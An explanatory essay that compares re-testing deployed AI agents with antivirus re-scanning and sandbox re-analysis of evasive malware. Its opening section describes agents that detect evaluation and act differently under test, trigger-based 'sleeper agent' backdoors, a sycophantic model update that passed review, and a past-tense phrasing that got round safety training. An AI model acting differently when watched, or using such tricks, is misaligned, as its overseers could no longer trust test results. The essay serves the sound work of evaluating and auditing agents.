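# Re-testing AI agents after deployment, and what malware re-analysis can teach

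## Why a passed safety test can go out of date

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run over many steps to carry out a task. It can look something up, act on what it finds, check the result and continue, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Developers and their business customers usually test agents for safety before release. Re-testing means assessing an agent again at any point after release, either from its records or by running it again.

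Antivirus companies have long kept the files they examine, checked them again when they learn new signs of malware, and reversed their verdicts where needed. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who evaluate AI agents should learn from malware analysis, the discipline behind this practice.

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service agent on its website. A customer writes that the wrong shoes arrived. The agent looks up the order, confirms the mistake, sends a return address and pays the money back. If the refund would exceed £100, it hands the conversation to an employee. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an Amazon product that takes the same steps and escalates when a refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgement. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model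 Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) had already advertised agents that process refunds with no human involved.

Several companies may influence how the shop's agent behaves. One supplies the model. Another may supply the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and runs it as an agent. The shop writes the instructions and sets the £100 limit. All of these, together with the settings, permissions and safeguards, make up the agent configuration, which is everything that determines how the deployed agent behaves.

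Before launch, the shop can use simulations to test whether the agent will pay out money it shouldn't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark with a retail version in which a simulated customer has an identity, a history and preferences. The agent gets policy rules and tools to read and change the shop's database, including to issue refunds. Agents typically fail by breaking a policy, giving wrong information or leaving a transaction unfinished. Suppose the shop runs 500 conversations like these, finds no improper refunds and records that the agent passed.

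Many agents have no published safety test result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Even a good test of the model is a poor substitute, because whether the shop loses money also depends on the agent's tools, its memory and the refund policy.

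### How a verdict expires

A passed safety test covers one configuration of an agent, in one environment, for the kinds of misbehaviour its testers thought to look for. It also assumes that the agent acts in use as it did under test. The result can become unreliable if any of these conditions no longer holds.

An agent may change after it passes a test, even if its model does not. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life cycle of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers fix the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before testing, and conversations with users do not alter them, so on this account an evaluation stays valid until the next update. That is true of the model, but the shop can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, and an agent with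 memory carries notes from one conversation into later ones. A stored note that regular customers need not send back faulty goods would change who gets a refund without changing the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more worried about continual learning, in which the weights themselves update during use. In its example, a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction slowly stops refusing risky requests, without any attack, because most people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason. As of January 2026 no frontier model learned this way at scale, so for now the changes to watch are mainly new model versions, new instructions, new tools and accumulated memory. These may not account for all drift (change in a deployed agent's behaviour over time, whatever the cause). *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, found that performance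 also changed outside the recorded releases, so a team that re-tests only after a recorded release will miss some of the drift.

An agent's surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists redesigned interfaces, new permission prompts and altered tool interfaces as examples. If the shop's courier starts marking parcels "delivered" when they leave the depot, an agent that relies on that status will start rejecting honest claims.

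Users change too. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), an AI agent now phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers. The shop tested its agent against simulated people, but some of its customers may soon be AI agents that can repeat a request indefinitely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a booking agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens that have adapted their strategies. Deploying an agent also changes the conditions it faces, because once customers discover which story gets a refund, more of them will tell it.

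As *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts it, "a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure". The paper is about robots and other physical systems, but its list of causes includes new users, new tasks and new rules about what the system is authorized to do, and a refund agent can face all three.

A verdict can also expire because testers learn to look for something new. In May 2025 OpenAI explained how an update to its model GPT-4o had passed review despite being sycophantic, or too ready to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations OpenAI ran on the updated model tracked sycophancy. A refund agent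 with the same fault might agree that a parcel arrived damaged because the customer insists, and a shop that had never heard of sycophancy could easily pass it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives another example: researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get round a model's safety training. Unless the testers had already found the trick themselves, a pass from before that discovery is no evidence that a model resists it.

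Finally, the agent may have behaved differently under test, in which case the verdict was wrong from the start. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The shop's simulated customers might all have accounts created on the same day, or write in more complete sentences than real customers do. If the agent is stricter with customers like that, the 500 clean conversations are little evidence of how it treats real ones.

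Re-analysing malware can help when analysts have learned something new since the first test, or when a program behaves differently because it is being tested. Vendors re-scan stored files with updated signatures, which are the patterns a scanner uses to recognise known malware. Analysts also re-run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch a program safely. They alter the sandbox between runs to catch malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects signs of analysis.

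The practice helps much less with the other two problems. Analysts identify a sample, a single file, by a hash computed from its contents. Changing one byte makes it a new sample with no verdict yet, so analysts rarely have to ask whether an old verdict still applies to the file they are testing. The shop has no such fingerprint for its agent, part of which runs on another company's servers. The practice helps somewhat more with changed surroundings. Some malware fetches its instructions from a remote server and can be harmless one week and harmful the next, and running it again will sometimes show this. But malware analysts have no ready-made method for tracking a shop's customers, couriers and refund policy.

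### The argument from evasive malware

Aonzo and colleagues, security researchers at the French institute EURECOM, SAP Labs and the company depthfirst, address cases where behaviour differs under test. They start from the observation that a program can inspect the sandbox it runs in. For decades, malware has checked for traces of virtual machines and monitoring tools to determine whether to act. The behaviour an analyst records therefore depends partly on the analyst's own equipment.

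An agent with tools is in a similar position. It can read files, check the time and compare one tool's output with another's, so its inputs include traces of the evaluation. Aonzo and colleagues think an agent could plausibly change its behaviour in response to such traces when it works over many steps, can probe its environment and interpret what it finds, and is under some pressure that makes appearing safe useful. The refund agent meets the first two conditions. It arguably meets the third if the shop's staff keep adjusting its instructions until it passes.

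They add that the problem may be worse for agents than for malware. Malware checks something technical, roughly whether it is in a virtual machine, while an agent can be trying to work out whether its actions are real, and almost anything may bear on that. An analyst has to fake a computer to fool malware, but the shop has to fake a consistent customer, purchase and complaint to fool the refund agent.

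They recommend working out in advance what an agent could observe about its evaluators and what it would gain by reacting. They also recommend running the same tasks under several versions of the test set-up and reporting the worst result, and using shadow runs, in which the agent works in a realistic setting while the operator holds back its irreversible actions. Finally, they suggest treating an agent's probing of its environment as a warning sign and limiting it, and repeating adversarial audits at unpredictable times after deployment.

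That last recommendation is a single line at the end of the last item in the list, with no procedure for carrying it out. An organization that wanted to follow it would still have to decide what to keep from the original test, how often to audit, how to make the audit look like ordinary business, and what result should overturn a pass.

### The objection that agents are not malware

It is fair to ask why methods built for evasive malware, which someone writes to get past a scanner, should apply to the refund agent. Nobody wrote the agent to steal from the shop, and it may have no stable aims of any kind.

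Aonzo and colleagues anticipate this and write, "We do not claim that agents are malware". Their analogy is about how to evaluate agents. An agent can behave differently in tests than in use because of deliberate training, the wording of a prompt, incentives in the scaffold, or training that rewarded slightly the wrong thing. The measurement problem is the same in each case. Suppose the shop's staff reword the instructions until the simulated customers stop getting improper refunds. The final wording may work well with simulated customers but badly with real ones, who talk differently, so the test verdict can be wrong even though no one has deceived anyone.

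More testing of the same kind doesn't help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent would pay 2% of fraudulent claims in real use, but in nine out of ten simulated claims it reacts to something artificial and refuses. Its failure rate under test is then a tenth of 2%, or 0.2%. The shop should expect one bad refund in 500 simulated frauds, compared with ten in 500 real ones. Running 50,000 more simulations would give a very precise estimate of the 0.2%, but the shop could find the 2% only by changing the test conditions.

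So the reply is a reason to check, but it does not show that there is usually much to find. Aonzo and colleagues say that the evidence is preliminary and comes from controlled conditions. Their most vivid example is the "sleeper agent" experiments, in which a model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a different year in the prompt. The researchers trained the trigger in on purpose, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible and can survive standard safety training, but not how often it arises unintentionally. Evidence that models can tell tests from real use has a similar limit, since an agent may recognise a test and still behave the same way.

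*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether models answered multiple-choice or open-ended questions. Question format can produce a difference this large without any hidden motive in the model, so a gap between test and use is weak evidence of evasion. Scaffolds that left the content of the task intact had little effect on the results, which suggests that a good deal of variation in set-up is harmless.

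Although the cause doesn't matter to the measurement problem, it does determine which re-test will work. If the agent is reacting to the odd phrasing of simulated customers, more realistic simulations will fix the test. If it is reacting to a rare trigger, realism alone won't help, and someone has to find the trigger. If it is adapting to whatever the testers do, they have to hide their methods from it and vary them. Malware analysts can plan for an opponent who adapts because they usually have one. The shop doesn't know which of these situations it is in, if any, so it would be odd to spend as though the worst were certain.

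### Matching the steps

Most steps of malware re-analysis have a counterpart for agents. When someone searches for a newly discovered problem, the agent's transcripts (stored records of its inputs, tool calls and outputs) take the place of the stored file. Re-running is less comparable, because a file's behaviour depends mostly on the file itself, while an old refund conversation depends on an order database that has since changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) identifies tool use as the hardest setting to simulate for the same reason.

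| Malware re-analysis | Counterpart for AI agents | The shop's refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the file, identified by its hash | Record the agent configuration and keep the transcripts | Model version, instructions, £100 limit, past conversations |
| Re-scan stored files with new signatures | Search stored transcripts with new graders (models or people that label misbehaviour) | Find refunds granted only because the customer insisted |
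| Run the file again | Replay: give the agent the opening of a past task and generate its next steps afresh | Put last spring's disputed order to today's version |
| Run it in an altered sandbox | Test under changed and unannounced conditions, including shadow runs | Send in realistic claims and stop the payment at the last step |
| Reverse the verdict and update scanners | Change the verdict, then restrict, repair or withdraw the agent | Lower the limit, or send all refunds to staff |
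| Choose which files to re-examine, and when | Set a schedule and a budget for re-tests | Re-test after a model update, and at irregular intervals |

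## How antivirus vendors re-scan files they have already cleared

Suppose an accounting firm receives an email with a small program attached that its antivirus vendor has never seen. The vendor's software scans the file, finds no matching signature, marks it clean and lets the email through. It also computes the file's SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters, and stores the file under that hash with the date and result of the first scan.

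Twelve days later, an analyst at the vendor investigates a break-in at another company and finds a similar program there. The analyst writes a signature based on a distinctive sequence of bytes in that program. The vendor checks its stored files for the signature and finds a match in the accounting firm's program. It changes the verdict to malicious and sends the file's hash to its customers' antivirus software. At the accounting firm, the software identifies the computers that have the file, alerts the staff and quarantines every copy by moving it somewhere it can't run. Staff can restore the file later if the new verdict turns out to be wrong.

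None of the scans involved running the program. Re-scanning therefore takes little computing, but it can miss harmful code that a program unpacks only when it runs, which is one reason analysts also run samples again. Quarantining the file doesn't undo what the program has already done, so the firm still has to find out what it did in those twelve days.

Vendors call this retroactive or retrospective detection. In a "retrospective test", by contrast, antivirus reviewers try a product with old signatures on malware that appeared later.

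### How much a first clean verdict is worth

A signature can only match malware an analyst has already seen, so it is least effective when a file is new. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial malware detectors, found that signature-based products caught about 4% of never-before-seen malware. Products that used machine learning caught about ten times as much but still missed more than half.

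VirusTotal, an online service, checks each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products, and few malicious files get past all of them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) identified 6,315 files, uploaded from September 2023 to December 2024, that no product flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged in a re-scan 30 or more days later. Its main collection from the same period has about 1.6 million malicious files. The 6,315 don't include malicious files that every product still misses, because a re-scan can't reveal them.

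Researchers who need a set of harmless files therefore don't rely on a first clean scan. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after its first upload. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, is stricter. It labels files with no detections "undetected" rather than benign, because some of its samples with no detections later turned out to have links to malicious behaviour. Of 44,457 undetected files, it marks 25,835 as benign with high confidence, based on evidence about where the software came from and whether it can be trusted, but even this label is not meant to be treated as ground truth.

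### Which files get a second scan

No vendor can re-scan everything all the time. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) covers 328 million scan reports on 235 million files from a single year, an average of about 1.4 reports per file, so at least three in five files had only one. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) notes that VirusTotal re-scanned apps only when users asked. Joyce and colleagues also had to request some of their re-scans.

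ReversingLabs, a company that sells file analysis, puts its total at over 10 billion classified files and says it reprocesses more than 8 million a day. At that rate, one pass through the whole collection would take almost three and a half years, so the company needs rules about which files come first. ReversingLabs' *Analysis Rescans* gives three for automatic re-scans with updated antivirus signatures:

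- If the company considers a sample to be of special interest, it schedules a re-scan 24 hours after the sample first appears.
- If several sources submit the same sample, the company re-scans it at each submission.
- If a sample is a candidate for whitelisting, meaning a place on the list of files to treat as safe, the company re-scans it unless it has had at least two scans in the last 14 days.

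The whitelisting rule makes sense because other tools may stop checking a file once it is on a list of safe files, which makes a mistake hard to recover from. ReversingLabs repeats its own static analysis, in which it takes a file apart without running it, only when someone submits the file again or disputes its classification. A customer who looks up a hash gets the most recent stored result, which may be old, and has to request a new scan separately.

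Another way to choose which files to re-scan is to predict which verdicts will change. In the abstract of a talk on VirusTotal's data, David Krisiloff reports that machine learning models can generally predict changes in detection over time, and so identify the files most likely to get a different label. This would be a sensible way to allocate a limited number of daily re-scans, but a model trained on past reversals will presumably be worst at predicting reversals unlike those it was trained on.

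Vendors also differ in how they deliver a changed verdict to customers. Trellix's *Retroactive detection* describes an email security appliance that keeps a database of past submissions. Trellix regularly sends it the SHA-256 hashes of newly identified malicious files, and the appliance compares them with every submission it had classified as harmless. By default, it checks submissions of any age. If a hash matches, the appliance marks the old attachment as malicious and raises an alert. Comparing hashes takes very little computing, which probably makes the unlimited look-back practical, but it finds only exact copies. Catching an altered copy would require re-scanning the contents.

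Cisco's firewalls receive notice of changed verdicts for a much shorter period after checking a file. According to Cisco's *Retrospective Disposition Changes*, the company's cloud service sends a notice when the verdict changes on a file that the customer's system looked up in the past week. The firewall can then act the next time it detects someone transmitting the file. The notice doesn't remove a copy that has already arrived, and the accounting firm would get no notice because its file's verdict changed after twelve days. Cisco also sends notices when a blocked file turns out to be clean, since false alarms can do harm too, such as stopping a company's payroll software from working.

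### Running new rules over old files

Analysts can also search an archive themselves, usually with YARA rules, which list text or byte patterns and state which combination counts as a match. VirusTotal's *Recap on latest rollouts, from generative AI to integration in 3rd-party technologies* (2023) describes two ways to use these rules. Livehunt applies a rule to files as people upload them. Retrohunt applies it to files that VirusTotal already holds, to trace a campaign, find the first instance of an attack or discover malware that nobody had recognised.

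A loosely written rule will match thousands of harmless files. Since 2019, VirusTotal has let users test a rule on a collection of known-good software before they start a full search. The test takes little effort and gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect.

Retrohunt still needs someone to write the rule, a limit illustrated by Flame, spying malware that became front-page news in 2012. Mikko Hypponen of the antivirus company F-Secure wrote an account of how his company had missed it. An analyst at Iran's computer emergency response team had emailed him about malware the team had found on Iranian computers. F-Secure searched its archive for related samples and found that it already had copies of Flame from 2010 and 2011. The copies had come in through automated reporting, and the system had never flagged them for close examination. Other antivirus firms found signs that they had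 received samples even earlier.

Flame's developers had made it easy to overlook. Ordinary malware often scrambles its own code, which can look suspicious. Flame used common software libraries, including the database SQLite and the scripting language Lua, and so looked more like a business database system. Hypponen also believed the attackers had tested it against the relevant antivirus products before releasing it. Researchers had a similar experience with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. After learning of it, they searched their archives and found that other malware had already used one of its exploits without anyone noticing.

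F-Secure's archive did not help the company find Flame until the email from Iran arrived. After that, F-Secure could quickly tell from the archive how long Flame had been around. A shop's stored agent transcripts will likewise help only once someone knows what to look for.

Researchers can find missed malware without a tip-off if they have a good question to ask. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company SentinelOne found fast16, sabotage malware that seems to predate Stuxnet by at least five years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, SentinelOne's Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade had noticed that Flame and other state-backed malware contained a built-in Lua engine, one of the libraries that had helped to disguise Flame. They wanted to know whether anything older had one too, and their search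 led them to svcmgmt.exe, a file that looked like an ordinary Windows service program and had a creation date in August 2005. HackingPassion, a small security site, says that someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal in October 2016 and almost no antivirus product had flagged it. It then sat there for more than nine years.

The wait for a usable rule varies widely. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) measured how long malware families existed before a specific rule for them appeared in its collection of public YARA rules. The delay was 0 days for WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, and 2 days for Sunburst, which came hidden in a software update. It was 1,236 days for Emotet and 4,589 days, over twelve years, for the banking malware QakBot. Vendors also have private signatures, so these figures are weak evidence of when commercial products began to catch each family.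 They do suggest that publicity strongly influences which threats volunteers write rules for.

### How often verdicts change

Flame and fast16 are extreme cases. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) studied more typical files in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They followed 14,423 Windows programs that users first uploaded to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. On that day, about half had a malicious label from at least one of VirusTotal's scanners, called engines. The researchers had VirusTotal re-scan every file daily until 30 September 2019 and recorded the labels from 65 engines.

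Each engine's daily labels for a file form a row of zeros (benign) and ones (malicious). A flip is any change from one day to the next. Zhu and colleagues counted 2,571,809 flips. Of these, 68% belonged to what they call hazards, where an engine changes its label and changes it back the next day, as in 0-1-0 or 1-0-1. Only 19% of the files that every engine cleared on the first day received no malicious label during the whole period. Much of this flagging was noise, since removing the hazards raised the number of files that no engine ever flagged from 1,352 to 5,289.

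Most flips had an ordinary cause. In 67% of cases, the vendor had updated the engine between the two scans, which is consistent with vendors changing verdicts as they learn more. Another 3% seem to have occurred because an update had reached only some of VirusTotal's machines. On one day, this made a single engine briefly change its label on 3,739 files. In 15% of cases, an engine with the same version number and update date gave different verdicts on the same file, and Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation. VirusTotal's data were too incomplete to classify the rest.

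Labels flipped in every week of the study, and even from day 50 to the end, fewer than 10% of files kept the same label from every engine. With only the five steadiest engines, 88% of files were stable from the first day. That improvement is suspect, though, because one of the five, Avast-Mobile, labelled every file benign and so never detected any malware.

A better remedy is to require several engines to agree. The rule is to call a file malicious on a given day if at least *t* engines label it malicious. Zhu and colleagues calculated what would have happened to the files' overall verdicts under different values of *t*:

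| Engines that must agree (*t*) | Always benign | Verdict changed at least once | Always malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.4% | 41.6% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 3.1% | 48.6% |
| 40 | 53.3% | 30.2% | 16.4% |

Requiring two engines to flag a file instead of one removes nearly all the instability. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 65 engines wrongly flags a harmless file on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. On a given day, the chance that at least one engine flags it is about 6%, but the chance that two or more do is about 0.2%. A very high threshold makes verdicts unstable again, because many malicious files then have close to the required number of votes, and a few engines changing their labels will change the verdict. Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share of files with changing verdicts below 10%.

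Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 104 relied on a single snapshot of the scan results. Of the 93 that explained how they turned the antivirus engines' labels into a verdict, 50 counted a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it.

A threshold can give the wrong verdict for two reasons. First, the engines are not independent, although the calculation above assumed they were. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose labels were nearly identical, and others whose labels seemed to follow another engine's, so two votes may be one vote counted twice. Joyce and colleagues dealt with this by requiring five products with no known licensing, ownership or data-sharing ties. Second, a stable verdict can be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of harmless programs, as legitimate companies sometimes do to protect it, some engines,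 including reputable ones, flagged many of the programs as malware.

A threshold that works now may also stop working. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* found that VirusTotal regularly changes which engines appear in its reports, including engines that label an app correctly, and concluded that researchers should recalculate the threshold from the latest scans. Zhu and colleagues' results look more reassuring partly because they left out the 13 engines that joined or left VirusTotal during their study.

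### Slow signatures and lost detections

*We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) examined how soon a re-scan is worth doing, using malware collected in 2017 and 2018 from a worldwide repository and a Brazilian incident response team. The researchers took samples that were new to VirusTotal and submitted them every day for 30 days. Of the Windows programs that at least one engine had detected by day 30, fewer than half were detected on the day of the first scan. Detection of the worldwide samples reached 55% within four days but took until day 23 to reach 65%. This slow rise is more informative than the 100% detection reached on day 29, which was bound to happen by day 30 because the researchers had excluded any sample that no engine had detected by then.

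Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, found a smaller improvement over a similar period. They checked 1,500 samples daily for 90 days. The average share of engines that flagged each sample rose from about 64% to almost 69% in the first 30 days and then stayed flat. The samples came from a site where security researchers share malware, so people had already recognised them as malicious, which may be why the starting figure was so high. Averages also hide the difficult cases. In the study's larger collection, older scans of one family, valyria, showed no better detection than recent ones.

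Both studies suggest that routine re-scans provide most of their benefit in the first month. Re-scanning every file daily after that would find little, and it would not have found Flame, because new signatures for other malware don't help detect a file that resembles none of it. It makes more sense to search old files again when someone has a new signature or a new question.

Antivirus engines also sometimes stop detecting files they once flagged. Botacin and colleagues found that at least one engine did this for more than half of the Windows samples during the 30 days. In over 90% of cases, the sample's detection rate had returned to its earlier level or higher by the last day. Even a temporary loss leaves that engine's users unprotected against the file until detection returns.

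Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) had already studied these losses, which they call regressions, in *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*. They collected 2,185 pieces of malware with honeypots, which are decoy systems that invite attack, and sent them repeatedly to as many as 46 engines over 135 days. Vendors differed widely, with Trend Micro's HouseCall regressing on 537 samples and Comodo on none.

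Gashi and colleagues could observe only the engines' outputs, so their explanations are informed guesses. A vendor may delete a signature because it has been causing false alarms, and so stop detecting the real malware that the signature also caught. Or it may merge many narrow signatures into a few general ones to make scanning faster, and the new signatures then miss some samples. A vendor that re-scans only the files it has cleared won't notice either loss. It also has to scan its known malware with each new set of signatures, much as software developers re-run their old tests after changing the code.

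## How analysts re-run malware that hides its behaviour during analysis

Suppose the accounting firm's antivirus vendor had run the emailed program in a sandbox on the day it arrived. The sandbox is a virtual Windows computer with little software on it. The program checks for a payroll application, doesn't find one and exits. The log shows no new files or network traffic, so the vendor sees no reason to change its verdict. Re-scanning the program won't help until someone recognises its code from another case.

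*Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2010) explains that a run reveals only the code that executes, which is often a small part of what a program can do. Some malware acts only before or after a certain date, and some waits for commands from a server that may be offline during the run. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) points out that a short run may end before a sample does anything harmful, while long runs reduce the number of samples an analyst can process in a day.

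Programs like these can look harmless in a sandbox even if they haven't detected it, whereas evasive samples detect the sandbox and then usually exit or do nothing of interest.

One response is to build a sandbox that malware can't recognise, but this is difficult and the sandbox can be slow. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues timed a program that compressed a tiny file. It took about 4 seconds in Anubis, their usual sandbox, and 77 seconds in Ether, which was designed to be harder to detect.

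Analysts can also run the same sample in several environments and compare the traces, the records of what it did in each. If the sample is active on one machine and idle on another, the analyst has a reason to investigate even without knowing what it reacted to.

### Telling evasion from ordinary variation

Two runs of a program can also differ for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as a later clock time, a different server response or a randomly chosen file name. Balzarotti and colleagues dealt with this by giving the sample the same inputs in both runs. They first ran it on a reference machine and recorded its system calls (requests to the operating system) and their results. They then ran it in the sandbox, where their software returned the recorded results whenever the sample requested a file, the time or network data. A lasting difference in the sample's requests therefore suggested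 that it had reacted to the sandbox itself. The software ignored brief mismatches, which small timing differences can cause, and flagged a sample only when enough mismatches accumulated.

They tested this on ten malware samples with no known checks for virtual machines. Five of the ten behaved differently in the two environments without the recorded answers, and none did with them. The method also flagged all ten samples in a second group, which used packing software known to detect the sandbox or fail in it. It added only about 1% to the running time.

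These tests were small and used samples whose type the researchers already knew. Both environments were also virtual, so a sample that recognised both could have escaped detection, although the researchers note that a physical computer could serve as the reference. When the software can't replay something, it tends to raise a false alarm, and the analyst loses some time re-running the sample in a slower system because of a harmless difference.

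In *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti measured the ordinary variation between runs instead of removing it. They ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes. For about a quarter of the samples, at least one lasting change, such as a created file, differed between runs in the same sandbox. Treating any difference as evasion would therefore wrongly flag many samples.

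Their measure of the distance between two runs is the number of actions that appear in only one run, divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs include ten different actions and share six, the distance is 0.4. For each pair of sandboxes, they calculated:

evasion score = largest distance between the two sandboxes − largest distance within either one

A sample's final score is the highest score for any pair of sandboxes. If its runs differ by at most 0.1 within each sandbox but by 0.8 between two sandboxes, it scores 0.7, above the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.4. The researchers also replaced random file names and user names with placeholders before comparing runs.

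The threshold gave the right answer for all but one of the 185 samples that the researchers had classified by hand. They had picked it using those samples, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others. In a larger set of 1,686 samples, it flagged 431, or 26%. A rule that counted any lasting difference between sandboxes would have flagged 990.

A high score still doesn't prove evasion. Of the 185 samples, 43 behaved differently in at least one sandbox, and only 23 of those were evading one of the two monitoring systems. The other 20 depended on something else about the set-up. Ten of them needed Microsoft's .NET software, which only one sandbox had. But these cases showed Lindorfer and colleagues that the Windows installation in their main sandbox lacked programs that some malware targets.

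### Adding a physical computer

All four sandboxes ran on the same emulator, software that imitates a computer's hardware, so a sample that recognised the emulator could have hidden its behaviour in every run and received a low score. In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) added a physical computer with no monitoring software on it. They compared its disk with a clean copy after each run and captured its network traffic from outside. For comparison, they used three sandboxes built on different technologies.

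The researchers ran each sample in all four environments at the same time, so that a remote server was less likely to treat the runs differently. They also gave every environment the same base software and simulated local network, and made sure that identical requests for internet addresses got identical answers. They ran each sample only once per environment. To reduce the effect of random names, they compared traces at several levels of detail, so two runs that each created a file would match at one level even if the file names differed.

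The final score combines the sample's distances from its behaviour on the physical computer, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃:

deviation score = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²) / 3)

Each distance lies between 0 and 1. Kirat and colleagues tried different thresholds on 111 samples they had confirmed as evasive and 119 that were not. At 0.84, every sample the system flagged was evasive, but it caught only 40.2% of the evasive ones. This is partly because, under the formula, a sample that hid its behaviour completely in two sandboxes and showed it in the third would score √(2/3), or about 0.82, and not be flagged. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would have caught more than half of the evasive samples, with fewer than 2% of the flags wrong.

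Kirat and colleagues kept the strict threshold for a larger experiment with 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013. They flagged 5,835, about 5%. That share isn't an estimate of how common evasion was, because they had selected samples based on the samples' activity in one sandbox and the threshold would miss many evasive ones. They also had no independent labels to check the flags against.

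Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical computer but not in any of the three sandboxes. An analyst using only the sandboxes would have seen no lasting changes in all three runs. Agreement between test environments is therefore weak evidence of safety if they all share a feature that real computers lack.

A sample can still hide its behaviour on a physical computer by waiting until the run is over, or by doing nothing unless a person seems to be using the machine. The system also records less about what a program does than a sandbox can, because it captures only network traffic and changes that remain on the disk.

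### How malware behaves on its victims' computers

Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, measured how much programs' behaviour varies outside the laboratory. They studied 7.6 million traces that an antivirus vendor recorded on 5.4 million real Windows computers in 2018. Users had started the programs themselves, and the vendor was monitoring them because its other checks couldn't tell whether they were safe. In August 2019 the researchers used VirusTotal's verdicts to label 2,424 of the files as malware, 1,621 as potentially unwanted programs and 22,443 as benign. Each file had run on at least ten computers.

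For each file, they counted the actions in every trace from the same week, such as creating a file or changing a setting. They then ranked the traces by this count and took the interquartile range, which is the gap between the counts a quarter and three quarters of the way up. The median gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for benign programs. They report six times greater variation in malware, although these medians give a ratio of just over seven. For file creation, they report a 15-fold difference.

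The interquartile range excludes unusual runs, such as one that stopped because somebody switched the computer off. When the researchers used wider ranges that include such runs, malware still varied more than the other programs, but it was harder to tell apart from them.

Malware behaviour also varies for reasons other than evasion. One sample of the Ramnit worm used a flaw in Windows 7 to gain extra privileges, which left hundreds of entries in the trace. It skipped this step on computers where it already had those privileges or that ran a different version of Windows. Tudor Dumitras, one of the researchers, said in CyberWire's *Malware sometimes changes its behavior* (2021) that even a sandbox that defeated evasion would miss part of the range of behaviour seen on real computers, because behaviour varies for so many other reasons.

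The variation can mislead analysts who rely on one run. Analysts often identify malware families by grouping samples that behave alike. Avllazagaj and colleagues tried this with four traces of each sample, from four computers, without labelling which traces came from the same sample. For a third of the samples, the traces ended up in more than one group, so a single file looked like several kinds of malware.

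### How many machines, and how long to wait

Analysts can still recognise a program whose behaviour varies if part of that behaviour stays the same. Avllazagaj and colleagues split file names, file paths and commands into short pieces called tokens, and discarded any token that also appeared in benign traces. They took the tokens from one trace of a malware sample and checked how many of the sample's runs on other computers those tokens would identify. They then added a trace from another randomly chosen computer, checked again, and repeated the procedure ten times.

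File-name tokens from a single computer identified 82% of runs on average. Tokens from three computers identified about 90%, and adding more computers helped little. Results for command tokens levelled off at four computers, and those for file-path tokens at seven. The paper therefore advises running a sample on three to seven different machines.

Recognising a program takes far fewer runs than seeing everything it does. Collecting every malicious file-name token for 90% of the malware required traces from 39 computers, even though the traces with the most tokens were added first.

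They tested the time between runs separately:

1. They took a trace of a sample from the first week in which it appeared, and extracted its tokens.
2. They took a second trace from the same computer one, two, three or four weeks later.
3. They used the first set of tokens to identify all of the sample's runs up to the date of the second trace.
4. From then on, they used the tokens from both traces.
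5. They compared the share of runs identified for each of the four gaps.

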